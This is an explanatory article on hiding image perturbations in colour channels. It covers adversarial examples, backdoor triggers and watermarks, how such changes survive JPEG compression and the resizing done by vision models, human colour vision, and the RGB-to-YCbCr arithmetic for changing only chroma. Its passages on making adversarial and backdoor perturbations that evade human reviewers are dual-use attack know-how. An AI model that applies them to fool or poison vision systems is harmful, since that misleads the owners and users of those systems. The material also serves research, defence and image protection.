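# Hiding Image Perturbations in Colour: Luma-Chroma Conversion, Chroma Subsampling and Human Vision

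## What it means to hide a change in an image's colour

Hiding a change in an image's colour means altering the colour of its pixels while leaving their brightness nearly the same. People see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, so they may not notice the change, but a machine-learning model still receives the changed pixel values. Attackers can use such changes to make a model misread an image or to plant a hidden pattern in its training data, and owners can use them to mark or protect their pictures.

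Georges Valensi patented the separation of brightness from colour for television in 1938, long before machine learning, so that black-and-white sets could display a colour broadcast using only its brightness signal. Digital video and the JPEG image format still split pictures this way, and they usually save space by storing colour more coarsely than brightness.

### One photograph, two recipients

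A person looking at a photograph may see a red bicycle against a brick wall, but a model receives an array of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that an AI model largely wrote, describes the usual format as a grid of pixels, each holding one number for each of the red, green and blue (RGB) channels. Each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the format allows), so 255, 255, 0 is bright yellow. A 12-megapixel photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels contains 36 million numbers.

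A program can convert a pixel's three numbers into one value for brightness and two for colour. The brightness value, luma, is a weighted sum of red, green and blue in which green counts most and blue least. A black-and-white copy of the bicycle photograph would consist of luma alone. The two colour values, together called chroma, measure roughly how far blue and red each differ from luma. Luma is not quite the same as luminance, the physical intensity of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity, because image files do not store their values in proportion to light. Many papers use "luminance" and "chrominance" for luma and chroma.

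Once the picture is in this form, it is easy to change one part without changing the other. Raising a pixel's red value by 8 and lowering its green value by 4 makes the pixel slightly redder but barely changes its luma. Raising its red, green and blue values by 8 each makes it lighter but leaves its chroma unchanged. Only the second change would show in the black-and-white copy of the bicycle.

### Perturbations, triggers and watermarks

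A perturbation is a deliberate change to an image's pixel values that its maker intends to be small or unseen. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the maker allows to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value rise or fall by up to 8 steps, so both of the changes just described fit within it. An original image x becomes x + δ, where the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change to any value in the image. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) lists the other common choice, the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes and so permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest are unchanged.

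A perturbation budget limits how much pixel values can change, which is a poor guide to what people notice. Birchfield's textbook demonstrates this with 2,000 random pairs of colours, each pair exactly 30 units apart in RGB. In L\*a\*b\*, a colour space designed to make distance match perceived difference, the same pairs were between 3.0 and 38.1 units apart. Two perturbations that use the same budget can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are, so it matters where in the colour space a change goes.

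An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) gives an example using a stock photograph of peppers, a budget of 16/255 and a small image classifier called SqueezeNet. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the model's error, changed the classifier's answer from "bell pepper" to "doormat". A second method, which takes many smaller steps, changed it to "maraca".

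A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the trained model gives an output the attacker chose whenever the pattern appears. Suppose someone adds a faint green tint to a few hundred training photographs of stop signs and labels them all "speed limit". A model that learned the association would classify ordinary stop signs correctly but classify tinted ones as speed limit signs.

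A watermark is information that an owner puts into an image's pixels for a program to read later. A photo agency might hide a different customer number in each copy it sells, then recover the number from a copy that leaks. A watermark can work without causing any model to make a mistake, but a program must still be able to find it.

### Two claims that can fail separately

The case for hiding a change in an image's colour assumes that people notice a change in chroma less than a change of equal size in luma. Otherwise, the change is no better hidden than any other. The case also assumes that models still respond to the chroma change strongly enough for it to be useful to whoever made it, since a change can be well hidden and have no effect on the model.

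An early experiment supports both. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) left luma alone and shifted the chroma values slightly sideways, so that the colours no longer lined up exactly with their shapes. The altered images fooled a classifier of small pictures up to 98.1% of the time. The team then showed people pairs of images, with no time limit, and asked whether the second was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants answered "the same" for 87.0% of identical pairs, 77.5% of pairs with shifted chroma, and only 50.5% of pairs in which an older method had shifted brightness and colour together. Shifting only chroma hid the change better, but the gap of almost ten points from the identical pairs means that some people noticed it. The viewing test used only ten original photographs.

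The evidence for the response claim is more mixed. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) reports that FGSM generally failed to find an adversarial example once the luma part of its perturbation was discarded. This is compatible with the result from Aydin and colleagues, who let their method run for 1,000 steps, whereas FGSM takes one. Together, the two results suggest that fooling a model through chroma takes more effort than a quick edit to an existing attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, by Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), gives a further reason for caution. When they ran ordinary attacks, free to change any channel, on 5,000 photographs, the luma channel of every photograph contained more of the perturbation than either chroma channel.

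### Who wants to hide a change, and from whom

An attacker at test time needs the least. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, such an attacker needs control over the test input and some knowledge of the model or a way to query it. The perturbation only has to work once, on one image, and the attacker can often check the result and try again.

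An attacker who poisons training data has more requirements to meet. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. The trigger must survive whatever the developer does to the training images, and it must look much the same when the attacker presents it again months later, perhaps through different software. Some attackers can also choose the labels on their images, while others have to plant the trigger in correctly labelled images.

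Once an owner publishes an image, anyone can copy, shrink or recompress it and pass it to a model the owner has never heard of. Besides watermarks, owners have begun to use perturbations as protection. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) compute a perturbation that makes a model's output less likely to mention the age, gender or race of people in a photograph. It removed up to 85.9% of such mentions. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) design theirs to disrupt a stranger's attempt to forge a scene from the picture with an AI photo editor. Both teams allow changes to all three RGB channels, not just chroma, but a perturbation confined to chroma would also need to survive shrinking and recompression.

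How well a change is hidden depends greatly on who is looking. A casual viewer sees the picture once, at ordinary size, with no original to compare it with. A reviewer, such as someone checking a training set or investigating a suspect file, zooms in and may put two versions side by side or display the chroma channels on their own. Birchfield says the loss from saving a typical photograph as a JPEG at quality 75 isn't noticeable "unless you zoom in". The same is true of many perturbations, because the eye is weak at seeing colour mainly in fine detail, and magnification makes fine detail coarse. A reviewer may therefore notice a change that a casual viewer misses. The participants in the chroma-shift study fall between the two, since they had the original beside the copy and all the time they wanted, but no magnified view of the chroma.

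### From file to model

After someone alters an image, it passes through several steps of ordinary software before reaching the network that processes it, and each step can preserve the change or weaken it.

The first is encoding, or writing the altered pixels to a file. Files normally hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. Values that would exceed 255 can also cause errors. Birchfield shows that plain 8-bit addition in a common programming library turns 220 + 80 into 44, because the count restarts at 0 after 255. That would leave an obvious dark spot. After that, the file format matters most. PNG keeps every value exactly, while JPEG discards detail that people are unlikely to miss, which is often what a perturbation consists of. *MissClick* (2026) reports an attack on models that locate buttons in screenshots. It succeeded 75% of the time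 against one model, but less than 21% of the time after the images were compressed as JPEGs at quality 75. The attack was not designed with compression in mind, however, and an attacker who expects JPEG can plan for it. Fine chroma patterns lose further detail because JPEG usually stores chroma at lower resolution than luma.

Social networks often re-encode the images people upload. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes the typical process as format conversion, resizing, enhancement and then JPEG compression, at a quality that depends on how fast the file must be sent. People may also share an image more than once, so a hidden change may have to survive this processing several times. To imitate repeated sharing, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 20,000 images through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram, between two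 and six times each.

Different programs decode the same image file into different arrays. *SysNoise* (2023) traces the differences to shortcuts in the arithmetic that unpacks a JPEG and to colour conversion. Some hardware decoders produce luma and chroma in a compact form, and converting that to RGB does not give the same values as decoding directly to RGB. Together with other mismatches later in the process, these differences lowered image classifiers' accuracy by up to 9.97% with no attacker involved. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) also found that libraries differ in how they convert luma and chroma back to RGB. Channel order can cause a larger error. The popular library OpenCV loads channels in the order blue, green, red, and a program that fails to reverse them will deliver a reddish perturbation to the model as a bluish one. A perturbation of several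 steps per value should survive small rounding differences, but it may not survive a channel swap.

Resizing is probably the harshest step for large photographs. Guo and colleagues point out that owners share pictures of 10 to 30 megapixels, which AI editors first shrink to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so fine patterns cancel out. If a perturbation resembles random noise and each side of the picture shrinks by a factor s, only 1/s² of the perturbation's energy remains, or a ninth when s is 3. In their measurements, a perturbation computed at full size changed an editor's output by 0.157 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The change fell to 0.077 when they halved the picture's sides and to 0.044 when they cut them to a third. A smooth tint spread over hundreds of pixels would survive far better. This is a problem for anyone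 hiding a perturbation in chroma, because resizing removes the fine patterns that the eye is worst at seeing.

The amount of shrinking depends on the model. The rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* reduces the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph to 1,269 by 952 pixels for the company's standard models, about a tenth of the original pixel count, and to 2,212 by 1,659 for its newer high-resolution ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions by default, while the older GPT-5.4 first shrinks the picture to fit within 2,048 pixels a side and then shrinks it further if necessary. The same file's perturbation can therefore reach one model intact and another only faintly. File size matters too. Anthropic's *Vision* guide limits each image to 10 megabytes on the company's own interface, and a detailed 12-megapixel PNG photograph would probably exceed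 that. The sender would then have to shrink the picture or use lossy compression, and the guide warns that repeated compression can harm the model's performance.

Normalising affects the perturbation less. The program divides each value by 255 to get a decimal between 0 and 1, and often shifts and rescales each channel to match the model's training data. These steps are reversible, and they scale the perturbation by the same factor as the pixel values in each channel.

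Finally, the network itself may or may not use colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and finds that training them to cope with changing light can leave them blind to colour. A hidden chroma change could reach such a model intact and still have little effect. As a remedy, the paper proposes varying brightness, contrast, sharpness and saturation during training, but not hue. In trials without an attack, robots trained this way never picked up an object of the wrong colour.

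## Why the eye misses fine colour detail

People with ordinary colour vision see colour in less detail than brightness. The difference begins in the eye and depends on how fine and how strong a pattern is. Vision scientists agree on the general shape of the effect, but their estimates of the finest colour pattern a person can detect differ by a factor of about four.

### From cones to opponent signals

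Daylight vision begins with cones, cells at the back of the eye that come in three kinds. L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Williams, Sekiguchi and Brainard (1993), in *Color, contrast sensitivity, and the cone mosaic*, placed the peaks of their sensitivity at 561, 531 and 430 nanometres, and assumed that only about one cone in twenty is an S cone. A single cone cannot separate colour from brightness, because a dim light at its best wavelength can produce the same response as a bright light at another. Colour vision therefore depends on nerve cells that compare the responses of different kinds of cone.

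The comparison yields three signals. Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, write them as L + M for light-dark, L − M for red-green and S − (L + M) for blue-yellow, with weights that depend on the background. Going from grey to a lighter grey changes only the light-dark signal. Going from grey to a slightly redder grey of the same luminance raises L, lowers M and changes only the red-green signal. Vision scientists often call the blue-yellow signal "yellow-violet", which describes the colours at its two ends more accurately.

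Luma and chroma are rough approximations of these signals, computed with simple arithmetic. A change that doesn't affect luma usually still changes the light-dark signal slightly. This matters because the light-dark signal carries much finer detail than the other two.

Williams and colleagues investigated where fine colour detail is lost. They used lasers to form striped patterns directly on the retina, which avoids most of the blur from the eye's lens, and compared people's performance with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that makes perfect use of the light the cones catch. The overlap between L and M cones weakened the red-green signal equally for coarse and fine patterns, so the loss confined to fine patterns had to arise in the nerves after the cones. The team had to multiply the red-green frequencies by 1.8 to match the light-dark results at the fine end, which means the red-green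 nerve pathway carries only about half as much fine detail as the light-dark pathway.

The eye's optics also blur blue-yellow patterns. The lens cannot focus all wavelengths at once and usually focuses the long ones, so the short-wavelength light that S cones respond to is out of focus. Marimont and Wandell calculated that S cones receive no contrast from patterns of 5 to 20 cycles per degree.

### Measuring sensitivity with stripes

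The standard test pattern is a grating, a set of stripes that fade smoothly into one another. Its fineness is the number of light-dark or colour cycles in one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. For light-dark stripes, contrast is the difference between the brightest and darkest points divided by their sum. The experimenter lowers the contrast until the viewer can only just detect the stripes. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by this threshold contrast, so someone who needs 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. Repeating the test for coarse and fine gratings gives a curve called the contrast sensitivity function.

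Wuerger and colleagues put the grating in one of four quarters of the screen and made the viewer choose which one, because asking "can you see it?" would mix up eyesight with willingness to say yes. Guessing gives 25% correct, so a score reliably above that is evidence of seeing. A computer procedure chose each new contrast from the viewer's earlier answers, so that most trials fell near the threshold.

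A colour grating must also have equal luminance throughout, or viewers may detect a difference in brightness instead of colour. One way to make it is to overlay a red grating and a green one, shifted by half a cycle so that the red peaks fall in the green troughs and the total light stays constant. The eye's optics can spoil this balance by blurring one colour more than the other, magnifying them differently, or shifting one sideways (Sekiguchi, Williams and Brainard, 1993, *Aberration-free measurements of the visibility of isoluminant gratings*). Each leaves faint light and dark stripes on the retina. People also differ in how bright they find a given red beside a given green, so a pattern balanced for one viewer may not be balanced for another.

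Mullen published the classic measurements in *The Journal of Physiology* in 1985. Mullen corrected for the eye's colour-dependent focusing and, for each stripe width, chose the ratio of the two colours at which sensitivity to the colour grating differed most from sensitivity to a single-colour, light-dark grating. The gratings filled fields of 2 to 23 degrees, wide enough for even very broad stripes to repeat.

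Sensitivity to both red-green and blue-yellow gratings was low-pass. It was highest for broad stripes, with no drop even below 0.1 cycles per degree, and fell steadily as the stripes got finer. Below about 0.5 cycles per degree, viewers were more sensitive to colour gratings than to light-dark ones. Above that they were less sensitive to colour, and they could not see colour differences beyond 11 or 12 cycles per degree. Moulden, Kingdom and Wink (1993) put the limit for light-dark gratings at around 30 to 40 cycles per degree.

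Later work supports the shape of the curve. McKeefry, Murray and Kulikowski (2001), in *Red-green and blue-yellow mechanisms are matched in sensitivity*, found low-pass sensitivity along every colour direction they tested. Wuerger and colleagues found the same low-pass shape at every light level they tested, from near-darkness (0.02 candelas per square metre) to outdoor brightness (7,000). Light-dark sensitivity instead peaked at 1 to 2 cycles per degree in all but very dim light.

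The crossing point is less certain, because it depends on how contrast is measured. L and M cones overlap so much that even a strong red-green pattern changes each cone's response only modestly. When Wuerger and colleagues expressed contrast as the change in the cones' responses, red-green sensitivity was higher than light-dark sensitivity, and on that scale it stays higher up to finer patterns than Mullen's 0.5 cycles per degree.

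Because colour sensitivity follows a low-pass curve, the eye's weakness helps to hide only fine colour patterns. A broad, smooth colour shift, such as a pink patch on a grey wall, falls where colour vision is at its best, so it could be easier to see than an equally strong change in brightness. A uniform tint over the whole picture is a special case because it has no edge within the picture to reveal it, and someone who has never seen the original may take it for the lighting.

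### How fine is too fine?

People can resolve finer colour detail than Mullen's limit of 11 or 12 cycles per degree. When Sekiguchi and colleagues used lasers to form red and green stripes on the retina, viewers could resolve them at 20 to 27 cycles per degree. The researchers attribute the lower earlier figures to optical blur, the limited brightness of older screens, and those screens' impure colours, which reduce the contrast of coloured stripes. They think blur was probably the most important cause, but note that earlier work had not got past 10 cycles per degree even after correcting for the eye's colour errors. Beyond the new limit, viewers no longer saw stripes but still saw a kind of grainy noise.

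Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, got much higher figures with an ordinary monitor. They mounted a 27-inch 4K display on a 1.6-metre motorised track and slid it towards or away from the viewer to change the fineness of a pattern without resampling its pixels. Eighteen people aged 13 to 46 sat in a dark room, viewed two intervals and had to say which one contained a grating. The limits were 94 pixels per degree for black-white gratings, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. Since a cycle needs at least two pixels, these correspond to 47, about 44 and about 26 cycles per degree.

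| Study | Light-dark | Red-green | Blue-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullen, gratings corrected for colour errors | not applicable | 11–12 | 11–12 |
| Williams and colleagues, lasers | 50–60 | 20–27 | about 10, from earlier reports |
| Ashraf and colleagues, sliding monitor | 47 | about 44 | about 26 |

*Finest detectable or resolvable pattern at the centre of gaze, in cycles per degree.*

Ashraf and colleagues do not compare their red-green limit with Mullen's or settle on one cause for their higher figures, but they describe several differences from other studies. They did not adjust the colours to each viewer, because they wanted results that apply to people generally. They used stripes with sharp edges, whose main component is 27% stronger than a smooth grating of the same contrast. Their viewers used both eyes and only had to detect that something was there, which is easier than judging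 its direction. The new experiment also counted any visible trace as detection, whereas a 1991 study by Anderson, Mullen and Hess removed the distorted traces that very fine gratings leave behind.

Optical blur cannot explain the gap between 44 and the laser result of 27, because the viewers of the sliding monitor still had the ordinary blur of their own eyes. Leaking brightness could still explain it. *Chromatic spatial contrast sensitivity estimated by visual evoked cortical potential and psychophysics*, which estimated sensitivity partly from electrical signals in the brain, also reports values above Mullen's from 4 cycles per degree upwards and suggests such leakage as a possible explanation. The yellow-violet limit of 26 is also hard to reconcile with Marimont and Wandell's calculation if only S cones were responding.

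Other recent work makes it harder to attribute the high figures to leakage alone. Sperling and Gan (2026), in *Measuring and controlling magno- and parvo-system contributions to grating acuity*, describe earlier tests in which people could judge red-yellow and green-yellow gratings finer than 30 cycles per degree. They generally did worse with yellow gratings that varied only in brightness. They did worst when the stripes differed least in their red or green component, even when the brightness difference was still large. Sperling and Gan take this as evidence that people were relying on colour itself.

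For hidden perturbations, the higher figures probably deserve more weight, even if leaked brightness cues explain part of them. Mullen was trying to isolate the colour pathways, but someone inspecting a photograph uses both eyes and an ordinary monitor whose colours haven't been tuned to remove brightness cues for that person. Any cues that leak in the laboratory can also leak on that monitor.

All these limits apply to strong patterns, however, and most perturbations are weak. Ashraf and colleagues fitted their results with a simple model:

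log S = log S₀ + k(1 + kₑe)ρ

Here S is contrast sensitivity, S₀ is a baseline, ρ is the pattern's fineness in cycles per degree, and e is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. The constant k is negative, so each extra cycle per degree multiplies the contrast a viewer needs by the same factor. Cutting a pattern's contrast to a tenth lowers the limit of visible fineness by a fixed number of cycles per degree, so a faint red-green pattern can disappear well below 44 cycles per degree. The straight-line relation holds only above about 10 cycles per degree, so it does not apply to broad tints.

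The term with e describes vision away from the centre of gaze. At 10 degrees out, the light-dark limit fell by a factor of 2.3, red-green by 4.9 and yellow-violet by 4.8, to about 41, 18 and 11 pixels per degree respectively. Mullen and Kingdom (1996) likewise describe a considerably greater loss of sensitivity for colour than for brightness. A viewer who looks only at the faces in a photograph may miss a chroma pattern in a corner that they would see if they looked straight at it. This does not help hide the pattern from a reviewer who scans the whole picture.

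Ashraf and colleagues argue that their red-green result casts doubt on chroma subsampling, which stores colour at half the resolution of brightness. The idea behind subsampling predates digital images. In 1950 Alda Bedford, an engineer at the American company RCA, described "mixed highs" for colour television, in which the broadcaster sends separate red, green and blue signals only for coarse detail and mixes the fine detail of all three into a single brightness signal. Engineers then tested skilled and lay viewers to see how far the colour signal could be reduced. With 4 megahertz for brightness detail, about 1 megahertz for colour was enough for most pictures. But the engineers were looking for the point at which the picture became objectionable, and people accept many differences they can detect. So a successful compression scheme is weak evidence that a change of the same size is invisible.

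*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) is the best current attempt to combine such results into one model. It was fitted to 18 datasets covering a pattern's fineness, flicker, size, colour direction, brightness, background colour and distance from the centre of gaze. Its average error is 3.59 decibels, which means it typically misses the measured sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5 (on the usual contrast scale, 20 decibels is a factor of ten). The fit left out datasets that used different colour directions for each viewer, so the model describes an average person looking at a standard pattern. It is a good guide for perturbations far above or far below the visibility threshold, but a poor one for those near it.

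### What this means at a desk

Fineness on the retina depends on the screen and on how far away the viewer sits. In the 2024 preprint of their resolution study, Ashraf and colleagues give the number of pixels per degree at the centre of a screen as

ppd = π / (360 · arctan(0.5w / (rd)))

where w is the screen's width, r the number of pixels across it and d the viewing distance, with the angle in radians. A 24-inch monitor with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is about 53 cm wide. At 60 cm this gives 38 pixels per degree. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has two pixels per cycle, so it lies near 19 cycles per degree.

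That is beyond Mullen's limit, just short of the range at which colour stripes became unresolvable in the laser experiment, and well within the limit measured with the sliding monitor. A strong red-green pattern at this pitch might therefore be visible, but a faint one probably would not be. Zooming in four times makes each image pixel four screen pixels wide and lowers the pattern to about 5 cycles per degree, where people can see colour stripes of enough contrast according to all three studies. Leaning in to 30 cm without zooming lowers it only to about 9.5 cycles per degree.

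Perturbations are harder to see on a phone. A screen with 460 pixels per inch, viewed from 30 cm, shows about 95 pixels per degree, so a pixel-by-pixel pattern is right at the limit of what the eye can resolve in black-white stripes. Software also has to shrink a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph to fit on most screens, which averages away the finest pattern.

The same averaging can remove the pattern before it reaches a model. If software shrinks each side of an image to a third, the finest surviving pattern has a cycle of six original pixels. On the desktop monitor at full size, that is about 6 cycles per degree, well within the range of human colour vision. Mullen's crossing point of 0.5 cycles per degree corresponds to a cycle of 76 pixels. A perturbation designed to survive shrinking therefore has to use cycles between these two lengths, where colour sensitivity is lower than light-dark sensitivity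 but far from zero, and it has to rely on low contrast as well as fine detail to stay hidden.

Brightness leakage makes a colour pattern even easier to see when zoomed in. Suppose every value in a flat, mid-grey picture is 128. If red is raised by 8 and green lowered by 4 in every other column of pixels, and the reverse is done in the columns between, luma stays almost constant. Luminance still varies, because luma is calculated from gamma-encoded values. The greenish columns emit about 4% more light than the pinkish ones, a light-dark contrast of about 2%. This is probably too weak to see at 19 cycles per degree. At 5 cycles per degree, people can often detect a contrast of 1% or less, so the pattern may be visible as faint stripes even to someone who cannot make out their colour.

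### Texture and differences between viewers

Laboratory gratings appear on a plain background, where they are easiest to see. Texture raises the detection threshold, an effect called masking. Masking is strongest when the picture already contains strong detail of similar fineness and direction to the pattern. In many models, the threshold rises roughly as a power of the texture's contrast once the texture is visible. With an exponent of 0.7, texture at ten times its own threshold would raise a hidden pattern's threshold about fivefold. A perturbation that is easy to see in a clear sky could therefore be invisible in gravel.

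According to Ashraf and colleagues, masking differs across colour directions and degrees of fineness, but dividing each contrast by its own threshold makes the results consistent. Switkes, Bradley and De Valois found in 1988 that a light-dark grating could make a colour grating of the same fineness easier to detect. A brick wall or a page of text may therefore hide a chroma change less well than its busy appearance suggests. Texture that varies in colour, such as a flower bed, is likely to hide it better.

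Sensitivity to fine colour detail also varies between viewers. Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in human optics explain idiosyncratic patterns*, measured red-green sensitivity in 32 people at five spatial frequencies from 3 to 18 cycles per degree. The patterns had the same colour balance for everyone, as on a real screen. The average curve was low-pass, as expected, but individual curves varied in shape and many dipped in the middle. The team simulated how 79 different sets of human optics would blur the patterns and picked the best match for each participant. These simulations explained 83% of the variation in the data, compared with 69% for the average curve scaled to suit each person. A perturbation tuned to the average viewer could therefore fall where some people's sensitivity dips but other people's does not.

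Age has a smaller and less certain effect. The castleCSF paper notes that contrast sensitivity declines with age, mostly because the lens grows more opaque and the pupil opens less in dim light. *Colour Vision Changes across Lifespan* reports that colour thresholds generally rise with age, but one of its two tests showed no significant change in the red-green direction. That test included only eleven participants aged 60 to 70, too few to rule out a modest effect.

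How colour blindness affects the visibility of chroma changes depends on which cones are affected. About one man in twelve of European descent, and one woman in two hundred, has missing or altered L or M cones. A person without M cones would see very little of the grey picture's stripes, because the added red and the lost green nearly cancel in the L cones. For someone without L cones, brightness depends mostly on the M cones, whose response falls by roughly 3% in the pinkish columns and rises by a similar amount in the greenish ones. That person has no red-green signal but receives a stronger light-dark pattern than someone with ordinary vision. Participants in both the sliding-monitor study and the work by Wuerger and colleagues had to pass a colour-vision test, so the limits measured do not cover colour-blind viewers.

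### Scoring invisibility without people

Testing viewers is slow, so most papers on perturbations use a formula that compares the altered image with the original. The simplest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It averages the squared differences between all the pixel values, giving the mean squared error (MSE), and converts the result to decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Higher is better. PSNR treats red, green and blue alike and ignores where the changes are.

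SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For windows x and y, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

where μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the windows, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Many programs calculate it only on a greyscale copy, which makes it almost useless for judging a change in chroma, since the greyscale copy hardly changes.

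CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. It starts from L\*a\*b\* and adjusts the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue to match people's judgments more closely. The smallest difference that people notice between two large patches side by side is about 1. Researchers often calculate the difference for each pixel and take the average, although pixels are much smaller than those patches.

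Two versions of the grey picture show the problem. One has alternating pinkish and greenish columns, while the other has a pinkish left half and a greenish right half. Both use the same two colours in the same amounts and stay within a budget of 8/255. On the desktop monitor, most people should see the stripes blend into an even grey but easily tell the two halves apart.

| Score | One-pixel stripes | Two halves |
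|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 33.9 dB | 33.9 dB |
| Average CIEDE2000 | about 6.7 | about 6.7 |
| SSIM on luma | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SSIM averaged over red, green and blue | about 0.75 | above 0.99 |

PSNR and CIEDE2000 give the two versions the same scores, because rearranging pixels on a flat background changes neither average. SSIM on luma gives both a perfect score. SSIM on the colour channels ranks them in the wrong order, because the stripes add variance within each small window, which SSIM penalises heavily, while the tint only shifts each window's mean. Any of these scores could therefore be excellent for a plainly visible change, or poor for one that nobody would notice.

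LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights learned from people's choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. It agrees with people better than PSNR does on many ordinary distortions, but it has no setting for screen size or viewing distance, so a picture gets the same score on a phone as it does at four times magnification. It also relies on the kind of network that adversarial perturbations exploit, so a perturbation that disturbs one network may disturb the LPIPS network too, raising the score without becoming more visible.

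S-CIELAB, which Xuemei Zhang and Brian Wandell introduced in 1996, adds the missing blur. The user supplies the number of pixels per degree. The program converts both images to light-dark, red-green and blue-yellow channels and blurs each according to how well people see detail in it, so the colour channels lose the most detail. It then converts the results to L\*a\*b\* and measures the differences pixel by pixel. At 38 pixels per degree, the blur would cancel most of the difference between neighbouring stripes but leave the two halves almost untouched, so S-CIELAB would correctly rank the difference between the halves as larger. Entering 9.5 pixels per degree, to represent the fourfold zoom, would restore some of the difference between the stripes.

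Visible-difference predictors also account for masking. They typically convert pixel values to the light a particular screen would emit, split each opponent channel into bands from coarse to fine, and divide the contrast in each band by the threshold from a contrast sensitivity function. They then reduce differences that texture would hide and combine the rest into a map or a single score. ColorVideoVDP, which Rafał Mantiuk and colleagues released in 2024, takes its thresholds from castleCSF and handles both colour and brightness. Such a model is the most suitable automatic check for a chroma perturbation, provided the user tries several viewing distances, including one that represents a reviewer who zooms in. Its result still describes an average viewer, and the errors in castleCSF carry over into it.

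### Testing with people

A viewer test avoids those modelling errors, but how much it proves depends on its design. Asking whether an image "looks natural" is a weak test, because people accept many odd colours in photographs and have no original to compare them with. A same-or-different test, in which the viewer sees two images and says whether they match, is more demanding. People sometimes report differences that do not exist, so the test needs either some identical pairs or a control group that sees only unaltered images.

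The chroma-shift study by Aydin and colleagues included identical pairs to measure how often viewers answered "different" when the images were the same. Without these pairs, a reader could conclude that a perturbation was invisible when viewers were just reluctant to answer "different", or that it was visible when they were quick to do so. Signal detection theory combines the rates of "different" answers for altered and identical pairs into a single measure, d′, which is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that viewers could not tell altered pairs from identical ones, however often they said "different".

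A forced choice, like the two intervals in the sliding-monitor experiment, controls for the same bias by making every viewer pick an answer, so chance is 50%. A score near chance is weak evidence that viewers can't see the change if the test is small. With 100 independent trials, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a score of 55% is consistent with both guessing and a modest ability to see the change. Averages can also hide a few people who spot it every time, and one such person on a team of reviewers may be enough to stop an attacker.

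## Converting RGB to luma and chroma, and changing only the chroma

To change only the colour of a picture, a program converts each pixel from red, green and blue into luma and chroma, alters the two chroma values and converts back. The arithmetic is short, but the process usually changes the brightness somewhat too.

### The JPEG equations

Most JPEG photographs follow the JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF), which a group of computer and telecommunications companies drew up in the early 1990s. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) gives the conversion as

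Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Cb = −0.1687R − 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128

Cr = 0.5R − 0.4187G − 0.0813B + 128

For the way back, let p stand for Cb − 128 and q for Cr − 128. Then

R = Y + 1.402q

G = Y − 0.34414p − 0.71414q

B = Y + 1.772p

R, G, B, Y, Cb and Cr all run from 0 to 255. The luma weights add up to 1, so a grey pixel with 100 in every channel has a luma of 100. Green has the largest weight because the eye's light-dark signal comes from the L and M cones, and a screen's green light is close to the peak sensitivity of both. Blue has the smallest weight because its light is far from both peaks. Full green on its own has a luma of 150, full red 76 and full blue 29. The exact weights suit the phosphors in 1953 colour televisions.

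The other coefficients follow from those three weights. Cb is blue minus luma, rescaled. On a scale where full intensity is 1, that difference runs from −0.886 for pure yellow to 0.886 for pure blue. Dividing by 1.772, which is twice 0.886, makes the range as wide as luma's, and adding 128 puts "no colour" in the middle of the 8-bit range. Cr is red minus luma, which reaches only 0.701 in either direction, so its divisor is 1.402. Converting back to RGB multiplies by the same two numbers.

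The green coefficients keep luma constant when Cb or Cr changes. Raising Cb by 1 adds 1.772 to blue, which raises luma by 0.114 × 1.772 = 0.202. To cancel that, green must fall by 0.202 / 0.587 = 0.344.

### Changing one pixel

Suppose a pixel in a brick wall has RGB values of 180, 90 and 70. Its luma is 114.63, its Cb is 102.81 and its Cr is 174.63. Raising Cb by 10 and converting back leaves red at 180, lowers green by 3.4 to 86.6 and raises blue by 17.7 to 87.7. The pixel becomes slightly more purple, and its luma is still 114.63.

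For a whole picture, the program does the following:

1. Convert every pixel to Y, Cb and Cr, keeping the decimals.
2. Add the chosen changes to Cb and Cr, and leave Y alone.
3. Convert back to RGB.
4. Round each value to a whole number.
5. Clip anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255.

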